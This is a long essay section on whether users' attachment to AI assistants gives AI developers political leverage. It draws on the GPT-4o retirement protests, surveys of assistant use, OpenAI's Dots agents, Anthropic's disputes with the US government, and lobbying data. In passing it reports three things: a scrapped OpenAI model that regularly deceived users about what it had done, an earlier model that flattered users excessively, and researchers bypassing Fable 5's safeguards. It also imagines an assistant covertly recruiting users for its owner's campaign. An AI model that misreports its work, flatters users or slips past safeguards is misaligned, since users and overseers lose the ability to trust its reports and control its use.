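OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT easily has the scale that platform power requires. After an OpenAI press briefing in December 2026, Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) that about 1.2 billion people use it each week, up from more than 900 million in February, and that more than 100 million pay for it. Paid use has grown more slowly than these figures suggest, because OpenAI's February count of 50 million subscribers covered only individuals, while the new one includes businesses. ChatGPT also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' Chinese news report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Counting both groups, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, or by roughly 70%.

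Weekly user figures count someone who looks up one recipe the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day, so they don't show how many people would miss it. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked more detailed questions in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of people who used at least one of seven AI assistants. They recruited through Reddit forums and professional networks in late 2025 and received 388 responses, only 180 of them complete. Almost 80% of the people who described their habits used AI daily. But most of the sample were technology professionals or students, so the general public probably uses it less.

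Their answers suggest that liking and habit are common among such users, and that trust and dependence are weaker. ChatGPT's users rated their satisfaction with it at 3.78 out of 5 on average. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most about AI assistants, the most common complaint, in 38 of 170 answers, was that the assistants made things up. Many people evidently use an assistant they don't fully trust, as many once did with Facebook.

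About 72% of the ChatGPT users in the survey had started with it rather than another assistant. They rated it 4.16 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had used another assistant first. Awan and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the gap, though people who had already tried something else may also have been harder to please.

The evidence on dependence comes from asking 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if its price rose by a quarter. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and ten would stop using AI tools altogether. Those ten could probably manage without an assistant.

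### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People's answers about an imaginary price rise are weak evidence of how they would react to a real loss. A better test came in August 2025, when OpenAI removed a model that some of its users loved. The model is the AI system that writes the answers, and ChatGPT is the app people use to reach it, so OpenAI can replace the model and leave the app looking much the same.

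*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. It was warm and agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it flatter people excessively.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. As part of the launch, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, people were posting petitions and farewells under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes the remark from press coverage.

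According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

OpenAI only partly restored GPT-4o. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the app could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. Subscribers who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in the conversations for which they most wanted it.

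OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the model's successor cold. Wu found that they posted even more than in August. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, although it kept GPT-4o available to programmers through a separate paid interface.

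OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only paying users could choose the model, so this figure makes attachment to it look rarer than it was. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted. If it meant all 900 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 900,000 people, or about 1.5% of the 59 million who paid. Others may have been attached to GPT-4o in August but got used to GPT-5 over the following six months.

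Even so, nearly everyone accepted the new default. Most people seem to have been in the habit of opening ChatGPT, and they kept doing so when the model changed. A much smaller group felt the loss of the old model very strongly.

### What the protesters wrote

Three researchers have studied posts about losing GPT-4o. Lai and Wu followed the campaign's hashtag, and Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared Japanese and English comments from the first two days.

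| Study | Posts | Dates | How the researcher chose them | Who classified them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482, from 381 accounts | 6–14 August 2025 | English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o | Two researchers |
| Wu | 61,846, from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | Original posts on X with the same hashtag, in 38 languages | An AI model, GPT-4o mini |
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | Posts mentioning 4o, over 90% of them from X | The researcher and an AI model |

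None of these samples represents ChatGPT's users. People who add #keep4o to a post have usually joined the campaign already, and those who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to post. A few people also wrote a great deal, and accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each. The studies can show what the protesters cared about, but not how common attachment is.

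Lai found relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated GPT-4o as a companion, in 402 of the 1,482 posts. One user who had named the model wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Of the 402 posts, 93 also described practical dependence. Another 99 posts described only practical dependence, such as a creative business's reliance on the model's ideas.

If attachment and practical dependence were unrelated, about 52 of the 1,482 posts would have mentioned both by chance, since 402 mentioned attachment and 192 mentioned dependence (402 × 192 ÷ 1,482). So the two seem to go together, although long posts also have more room to mention both. Emily West could only infer from Amazon's branding that customers might feel cared for by Alexa, whereas GPT-4o's users said they felt cared for. Lai warns, however, that people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

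Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had acted. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to discuss friendship or grief. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 16 made an argument about rights. This sample is very small, but it suggests that a slower withdrawal, with the old model available alongside the new one, might have caused less of a backlash.

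Wu's much larger collection of posts shows what the protesters wanted. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common was trust or an emotional bond with it (37%), followed by its style and the quality of its responses (31%). Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a shared working history. Among posts that made a demand, more asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility (46%) than asked for access to the model (42%). Many protesters seem to have trusted GPT-4o much more than they trusted OpenAI.

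These percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked the AI model's classification of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder, and has not checked its classification of demands this way.

It is also unclear what the protesters had lost. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) put GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They repeated each conversation five times and scored 2,100 replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting when someone was in danger (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional.

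This doesn't prove that the users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with their own product, which uses an AI model as the judge. The scores were so close to the maximum that any differences would be hard to detect. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for the protesters. If attachment depends more on tone and shared history than on anything a test can measure, a rival can match an assistant's quality and still fail to win over that assistant's most devoted users.

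### Attachment and the acceptance of rules

Naito draws the most directly political conclusion from the episode. He argues that attachment shortens the time when companies and regulators can easily change an AI system, because users come to experience even a safety update as the loss of a companion. After that, he thinks, changes become politically or commercially difficult.

Naito found expressions of attachment in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). English speakers were more likely to joke, insult or criticise OpenAI's conduct. He attributes the difference to culture, suggesting that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships and so express a loss of this kind as grief.

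The gap is too large to be explained by which 150 posts he happened to pick, but it may reflect how people write online as much as what they feel. Almost a third of the English posts were memes, in-jokes or otherwise impossible to classify, and people can joke about something they miss badly. The percentages also depend heavily on definitions. Lai found attachment in only 27% of English posts, even though that sample included only posts with the campaign's hashtag, which Naito's did not require.

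Naito classified reactions to a company's decision about its own product. He did not measure attitudes to regulation, although the study's subtitle refers to "regulatory acceptance". OpenAI's quick reversal supports his point that attachment can make changes hard for a company. We can only guess whether it would do the same for a regulator, because people might resent a safety rule more or less than a commercial decision.

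Attached users might welcome some rules. About 12% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection asked for fairer treatment when OpenAI replaced a model, such as reasonable notice or an adequate substitute. A law could require OpenAI to provide both. To find out how attachment affects support for regulation, a researcher would have to ask attached and unattached users about the same rules, including some that would protect a model and some that would restrict it.

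### Two or three assistants each

Most of the people whom Awan and colleagues surveyed were not committed to one assistant. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two in the past six months, and 53% had used three or more. Users were also almost equally satisfied with the leading products, rating Anthropic's Claude 3.80 and both ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek 3.78.

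Multi-homing, or using several competing services, weakens any one company's hold on its users. A user who dislikes a change to ChatGPT can open Claude in another browser tab, often without paying, and some ChatGPT users did move to Claude in 2026. An Uber rider in a city with no comparable service has no such option. Network effects are also weaker for assistants than for WhatsApp, because users can switch without persuading their friends to switch too.

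Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but they inferred this from how many assistants people used and did not measure what switching involved. Someone who tried Google's Gemini twice in the spring and used ChatGPT every day would count as using two. The respondents were also enthusiasts from Reddit forums about AI, who are the people most likely to try every new product. The survey is therefore better evidence that switching is easy for experienced users than that it is easy for everyone.

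The Keep4o protesters are the clearest exception. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service, and Lai also found few people talking about leaving. Lai explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (complaining to it). A user who believed that "Rui" existed only in GPT-4o could not take him to Gemini, so they could only complain.

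Businesses can also become tied to an AI developer, though for more practical reasons. In *Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship*, Nzembayie and Urbano describe start-ups that built their products around OpenAI's models and could not easily switch to another supplier.

### Agents with passwords and wallets

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, which mainly answer questions. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that carry out tasks over days or weeks, often without being asked each time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or watching several websites for a suitable flat. At first only subscribers to an expensive plan could use Dots, but in December OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan, partly to compete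 with Meta's agent, Muse.

*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords. American subscribers can approve purchases inside ChatGPT through a feature called Wallet. Muse is free, so it may reach people who would never pay for an assistant. Meta plans to make money from it by taking a share of transactions.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predicted that agents like these would be harder to leave than a website. An agent may learn about its user for years, and much of what it learns will be things the user never wrote down, such as which meetings can be moved. A new agent would start without that knowledge and do a worse job for a while.

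The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. A user should switch if:

*monthly advantage of the new assistant × months of expected use > one-off cost of moving*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival assistant would be worth $5 a month more to someone over the next year, or $60 in total. Suppose also that they value their time at $20 an hour. If they only use a chatbot, switching might take half an hour, or $10 worth of their time, so they should switch. If they use an agent, they might spend five hours reconnecting accounts, explaining their preferences and correcting early mistakes. That is $100 worth of their time, so they should stay even though the rival is better.

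Agents may also make multi-homing less practical. Two agents acting for the same person might both rebook the same dentist's appointment or pay the same bill, whereas asking two chatbots the same question does no harm and can be a useful check. People who now use three assistants may therefore choose one to act for them and keep the others for questions.

Agents may be easier to leave than Kapoor and colleagues predict. A person's emails, calendar and bank account mostly stay with other companies, and a new agent with permission to read them could learn a lot in an afternoon. The ease of switching also depends on where the user keeps other information, such as passwords. Dots can take passwords from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password, an independent one that would work just as well with a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues want rules and technical standards that would let people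 move between agents, and agents that answer to the user instead of a platform.

Users may not resist lock-in much, because it comes with features they want. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, long-term memory across conversations was the second most requested improvement, after image and video generation. They ran the survey about a year before Dots and Muse appeared, so their finding that people move freely between assistants may no longer hold for people who use agents.

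People also have to trust an agent far more than a chatbot. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a report by *Platformer*'s Casey Newton, who was impressed with his agent but pointed out how badly things could go once an agent has access to someone's messages and bank details. The day before the launch, OpenAI said it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI used an earlier model for Dots instead.

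If AI agents become hard to leave, users may depend on them without feeling much affection for them. Like electricity customers, they might welcome a regulator who made the company refund mistaken payments or limited its prices.

### Attached to a model, a company or a technology

People can be attached to a particular AI model, to the company that makes it, or to AI assistants in general. The kind of attachment determines which rules they would object to.

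Suppose a government ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model for encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance. People attached to that model would object, and so would people loyal to OpenAI. People who just found AI assistants useful would probably not mind, as long as ChatGPT offered another model or Claude was still available. If the government instead required OpenAI to keep old models running for a year after replacing them, people attached to the model would support the rule, but people loyal to OpenAI might side with the company against it.

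Among the people researchers have studied, the strongest attachment is to a particular model, and there is much less sign of attachment to a company. The protesters blamed OpenAI and often Altman personally, and the users in the survey mostly used several companies' products. Attachment to AI assistants in general is probably the most widespread, since people who use two or three of them evidently want what they all provide. But it helps any single company less, because users who lost one assistant could turn to another.

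Attachment to one model may become less common, because companies now replace models within a few months and few people will form a bond in that time. OpenAI said complaints about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1, but it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Dots could shift that affection from the model to the product. Each Dot is a cartoon character that its user can name, and Newton named his, a pillowy blue cloud, Kicker. If Kicker keeps its name, appearance and memory when OpenAI changes the model, Newton may hardly notice. Users' attachment to OpenAI would then be closer to customers' attachment to Amazon, which survives improvements to the service. OpenAI would also have more to lose if it had to shut Dots down.

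GPT-4o's users were strongly attached to the model, but this did not make them OpenAI's allies. If anything, they were more attached than most of Uber's riders, and many felt unable to leave, which is when Culpepper and Thelen would expect the alliance between consumers and a platform to be strongest. But Uber's riders saw a map without cars and a message blaming the mayor, whereas GPT-4o's users knew that OpenAI had withdrawn the model. If a regulator had ordered the withdrawal, many of them might have been angry at the regulator instead, and OpenAI could have encouraged that.

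## Whether attachment gives AI developers political leverage

Politicians might hesitate to withdraw a popular AI model if they expected its users to blame them. But governments can regulate AI developers in many ways that take nothing away from users.

### Which rules users would feel

Culpepper and Thelen's theory predicts that users will mainly resist rules that threaten a service they rely on. For AI assistants, resistance would therefore depend largely on whether a rule changes the model people use today or only how a company builds and releases the next one. The reactions in this table are inferences from the theory, not survey results.

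| Rule | What a user would notice | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | A familiar assistant changes or stops working | Strong, unless there is a good substitute |
| Stricter safeguards on a current model | It refuses more requests | Irritation among the people it refuses |
| Liability for harm | Perhaps higher prices or more cautious answers | Mild, and some users would welcome it |
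| Testing before release | The next model arrives later | Little, unless the company publicises the delay |
| Limits on training future models | Nothing now, slower improvement later | Little at first |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Nothing | Almost none |

Stricter safeguards would affect some users much more than others. In June 2026 Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, to stop people from using the model to find security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique that had worried the US government, but that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A programmer might have a harmless request flagged every week, while someone planning a holiday probably never would.

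Companies could pass the cost of a rule on to users, but the amount might be too small to annoy anyone. Suppose a testing law added $100 million (an invented figure) to the cost of a new model. If OpenAI passed all of it on to ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers, each would pay $1 more. A developer with 5 million subscribers would have to charge each of them $20 more, so its users would be more likely to notice.

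One reply is that a company can also present slower progress as a loss. For example, when the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners first, the company objected that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others. But it accepted the delay as the best route to a general release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

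The argument resembles Uber's warning to New Yorkers about long waits, but OpenAI's version was weaker because most people had never used the model being delayed. Uber could show riders a map of their own street with no cars on it. OpenAI's appeal would probably work better if the delay lasted years and people could see that users in other countries had something better. It might also work sooner on businesses, which plan around models they expect to get.

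### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic became much more popular during a dispute with the US government. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would end the company's contract and label it a national security risk, but Amodei refused to drop the exceptions.

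On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems and usually applied to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the same safeguards Anthropic had wanted.

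The next day Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week, and that it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Meanwhile, people on Reddit and X urged each other to "Cancel ChatGPT", and some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude.

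Not all of Claude's rise was due to the Pentagon. It had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Download charts rank apps by new installations, so they don't show how many people use each one. ChatGPT was still second, and its weekly audience kept growing during the year, though the boycott may have slowed that growth.

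The protest may have had more effect on OpenAI than on the government. OpenAI had to amend its agreement with the Pentagon, and Altman said he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Critics outside its user base were also complaining, so the boycott was not the only source of pressure. But customers who can leave in an afternoon have some power over a company, and the ease of leaving also makes them less likely to defend it when a government attacks it.

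Anthropic also had influential supporters. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of a tool for dealing with foreign adversaries. Former defence officials, including a former director of the CIA, wrote to legislators to object. The Pentagon made the designation official on 5 March anyway.

### The dispute in court

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to pause one of the designations, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

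On 27 August Rita Lin, a district judge in California, struck down the other designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

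A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation of Anthropic by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not carry out national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The government's lawyer had argued in May that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might set "new red lines" later.

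The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. It had started replacing Claude before the ruling. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November the legal writer Morse argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

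Lin's ruling helped Anthropic more than its new users did. Culpepper and Thelen expect platform companies to do worse in courts and other venues insulated from voters, but their prediction assumes that elected politicians are reluctant to attack these companies. When a president is hostile to a company, a judge who doesn't depend on voters may be its best protection.

### Why sympathy did not stop the designation

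Most of the sympathy came too late to deter Trump and Hegseth, who had announced their decisions before Claude reached the top of the charts. To hold back, they would have had to foresee that punishing Anthropic would make it more popular. They could still have backed down the following week, but that would have meant a public retreat.

The designation also left ordinary users' access to Claude unchanged, because it restricted purchases by the government and its contractors. The theory would not predict much consumer resistance to such a rule.

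Many of the new users seem to have signed up because they agreed with Anthropic about surveillance and weapons. Few of them could have come to depend on Claude within a week, so their support was closer to that of citizens backing a cause than to the consumer-platform alliance. Downloading a free app is also an easy way to show support, and it is weak evidence of how someone will vote.

Even a large number of sympathetic voters might not have worried the government. If, to use invented figures, 2 million of the new users were American voters and the dispute changed 5% of their votes, that would be 100,000 votes nationally, or about 230 in each of the 435 House districts. Trump was not on the ballot in November 2026, and many of Anthropic's new supporters had probably never intended to vote for his party. Some boycotters complained that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million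 to a political fund supporting Trump.

A president acting on national security is a hard test for platform power because he can act without a vote in Congress and keep some of his reasons secret, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess him. If Anthropic's popularity had stopped the designation, that would have been strong evidence of its influence. The failure to stop it is much weaker evidence of how the company would fare if Congress tried to restrict the Claude app.

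But users can sometimes outweigh national security concerns, as Trump's delays in enforcing the TikTok law suggest. TikTok's users would have lost the app without a sale, while the Pentagon's decision took nothing away from Claude's users. Trump had also come to like TikTok and was angry with Anthropic, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much users mattered.

The Pentagon itself depended on Claude to some extent, since the armed forces already used it widely. This is presumably why Trump allowed six months to stop using it. Amodei said he didn't want to deprive troops of important tools during a war. But this dependence gained Anthropic little except time. Lockheed Martin, one of the largest military contractors, said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on any single supplier of language models.

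### The suspension of Fable 5

A second dispute involved a rule closer to the kind that should provoke users. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using it or Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and said that other companies' models could find the same flaws. It objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

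When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order, developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, and companies rushed to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reported that Reddit users called the order short-sighted and impossible to implement.

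Complaints did not necessarily turn into political action. A Change.org petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, had apparently gathered 49 signatures by 23 June, ten days after it began. One obscure petition is a poor measure of how users felt. Google's 2012 petition against the piracy bills gathered far more signatures, but Google had promoted it to all users of its search engine.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption, called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, but it did not ask them to contact officials. Uber had built its campaigns around this kind of moment. Anthropic may have worried that a large number of messages would harden the government's position, as TikTok's campaign of calls to Congress probably had. It was already suing the Defense Department and needed the Commerce Department's cooperation.

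The more visible protests came from experts and legislators. More than 30 people from universities and companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom signed a "Free Fable" letter arguing that the suspension had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer networks (Defense One, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority for the controls and its criteria for lifting them (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

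The government lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped calm the dispute. Anthropic had added its new filter and offered officials early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the government's own research.

Anthropic had other reasons to settle with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company still relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would be wary of a company whose products the government could switch off. The settlement looks much more like a bargain between a company and officials than like officials giving in to users, though disruption to American businesses may have made the officials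 more eager to settle.

Even this was an imperfect test of attachment, because three days is hardly enough time to become dependent on a model, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Withdrawing every version of Claude after people had used it daily for several years would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

### Lobbyists, donors and draft laws

AI developers have mostly sought influence in the same ways as other companies. For *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 (11%) in 2022.

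Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of them, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the rest.

Tanglis and O'Grady's count of lobbyists doesn't support their conclusion that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. It includes any lobbyist who mentioned one of the subjects even once in a year, and it treats a hospital group asking how it may use AI the same as a developer fighting a safety law. Some corporate clients may even want stricter rules for their AI suppliers. The count is better evidence that legislators hear about AI mostly from businesses, which could distort their idea of what voters want.

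The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists working on these subjects, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had 51, slightly more than Amazon. The newer AI companies were not among the largest on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic also belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists to approach the White House. The number of lobbyists working on data centres rose from 68 to 406 in three years.

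OpenAI has also hired Chris Lehane, who has experience of organising users and worked on public policy at Airbnb. OpenAI could draw on the methods Airbnb used with its hosts, but a company can hire a skilled campaigner for many other reasons. Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer, which suggests a different emphasis.

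Political donations can work against a company that depends on consumers. Brockman's donation may have won OpenAI some goodwill in the White House, but it also gave people a reason to cancel ChatGPT. An arms manufacturer or a chemicals company can support a politician without worrying that millions of consumers will stop using its products.

Companies also try to write the law themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it could show a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was not precise enough.

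After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic had an obvious interest in making officials prove their case to a judge. The company has said publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, and that strong rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Safety advocates thought its bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Who must prove what, and to whom, could matter a great deal to developers, but few Claude users would notice. Companies usually do well on such questions through quiet politics.

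### Using AI and worrying about it

Americans use AI heavily but are still uneasy about it. In an October 2026 survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, most adults said AI was developing too fast, and 21% said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections.

These attitudes are compatible because people use the models that exist now, while their worry about the pace of development is largely about future models. Someone can rely on ChatGPT at work and still want OpenAI to take longer over its replacement. Rules that limit training or require testing before release would therefore affect users less than other rules would, and they would address a concern most Americans share. Politicians who support such rules may face less backlash from users than AI companies would like them to think.

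But people can worry about the issue without voting on it. Support for platform regulation can fall quickly in surveys once a question mentions losing a feature, and AI companies could exploit this.

Voters have been more decisive about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count, reported that the industry won only one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026, in Harwood, North Dakota. The news organisation Capital B found that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

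A data centre burdens the people who live near it but benefits users everywhere. Residents who vote against one can still use ChatGPT, because the company can run it from somewhere else. Airbnb had a similar problem, because most of its guests voted in other cities. The data centre votes therefore don't show that people would give up their AI assistants, or accept worse ones, to protect the local water supply. Places where residents had already organised against a data centre were also the most likely to hold a vote.

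Still, the campaigns give people a reason to consider how AI affects their community, not just how it serves them as customers. Higher electricity bills affect people personally, but their neighbours face them too, and a public meeting about a new building is easier to organise than one about model testing. A user who has never thought about how ChatGPT works may start to ask who pays for it. The Danish unions similarly connected cheap Uber rides to the welfare state.

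Fear for jobs could have a wider effect because it doesn't depend on living near a data centre. Tanglis and O'Grady quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's warning that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". An accountant who uses Claude every day may worry that it will take over her job, partly as a worker who wants to protect her income. She is thinking as a citizen when she also worries about her children's prospects, or about who will pay taxes if companies employ fewer people.

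The same accountant may become more dependent on Claude as her fear grows, because she needs it to keep up with her colleagues. She would probably oppose a ban that left her less productive than accountants elsewhere. But she might support a tax on AI companies, or a rule that made employers consult staff before replacing them, and her daily use would reveal very little about her views on either.

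### How AI companies compare with Amazon and Uber

The argument that AI companies will be hard to regulate mostly concerns what happens as people depend on them more. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when its suspension interrupted work at many companies. If a business had run its customer service and payroll through one developer's agents for three years, a sudden suspension could shut the business down. Politicians would know that its employees and customers had good reason to complain.

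An AI assistant could also be an unusually effective campaigning tool. Legislators could recognise Uber's form emails, but an assistant could ask each user a few questions and, in a few seconds, write a different letter using details from that person's life. Legislators would struggle to tell a letter someone had thought about carefully from one that took almost no effort, and might discount both. Users might also be alarmed to find that an assistant they consulted about private matters was recruiting them for its owner's campaign.

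People have plenty of alternatives and little loyalty to any one AI company, which weakens the case that attachment gives AI developers political leverage. In *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, the technology writer Dash (2026) calls the large AI companies "extremely vulnerable". He argues that software developers can already switch between suppliers easily, and that free models are about six months behind the best commercial ones. He wants users to reach every model through open tools that no AI company controls, so they could change supplier without changing how they work.

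Dash is urging people to act, and he overstates how many of them are angry. He also admits that the free alternatives are still too clumsy for most consumers. Programmers and businesses already use tools that make switching easy, so his case is strongest for them. It is weaker for people whose personal agents have spent a year learning their habits. Those users could give OpenAI or Meta something closer to Amazon's hold on its customers.

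Business customers make AI developers' position different from Uber's. When a company buys Claude for 10,000 employees, its purchasing department chooses the model. The company can't vote, and many of the employees, who can, may not care which model they use as long as it is good. The company can lobby for its supplier, as some of the "Free Fable" signatories in effect did, but that is instrumental power, and the support is conditional. A bank that uses Claude, for example, might oppose a ban on it but support a law making Anthropic pay for the model's mistakes.

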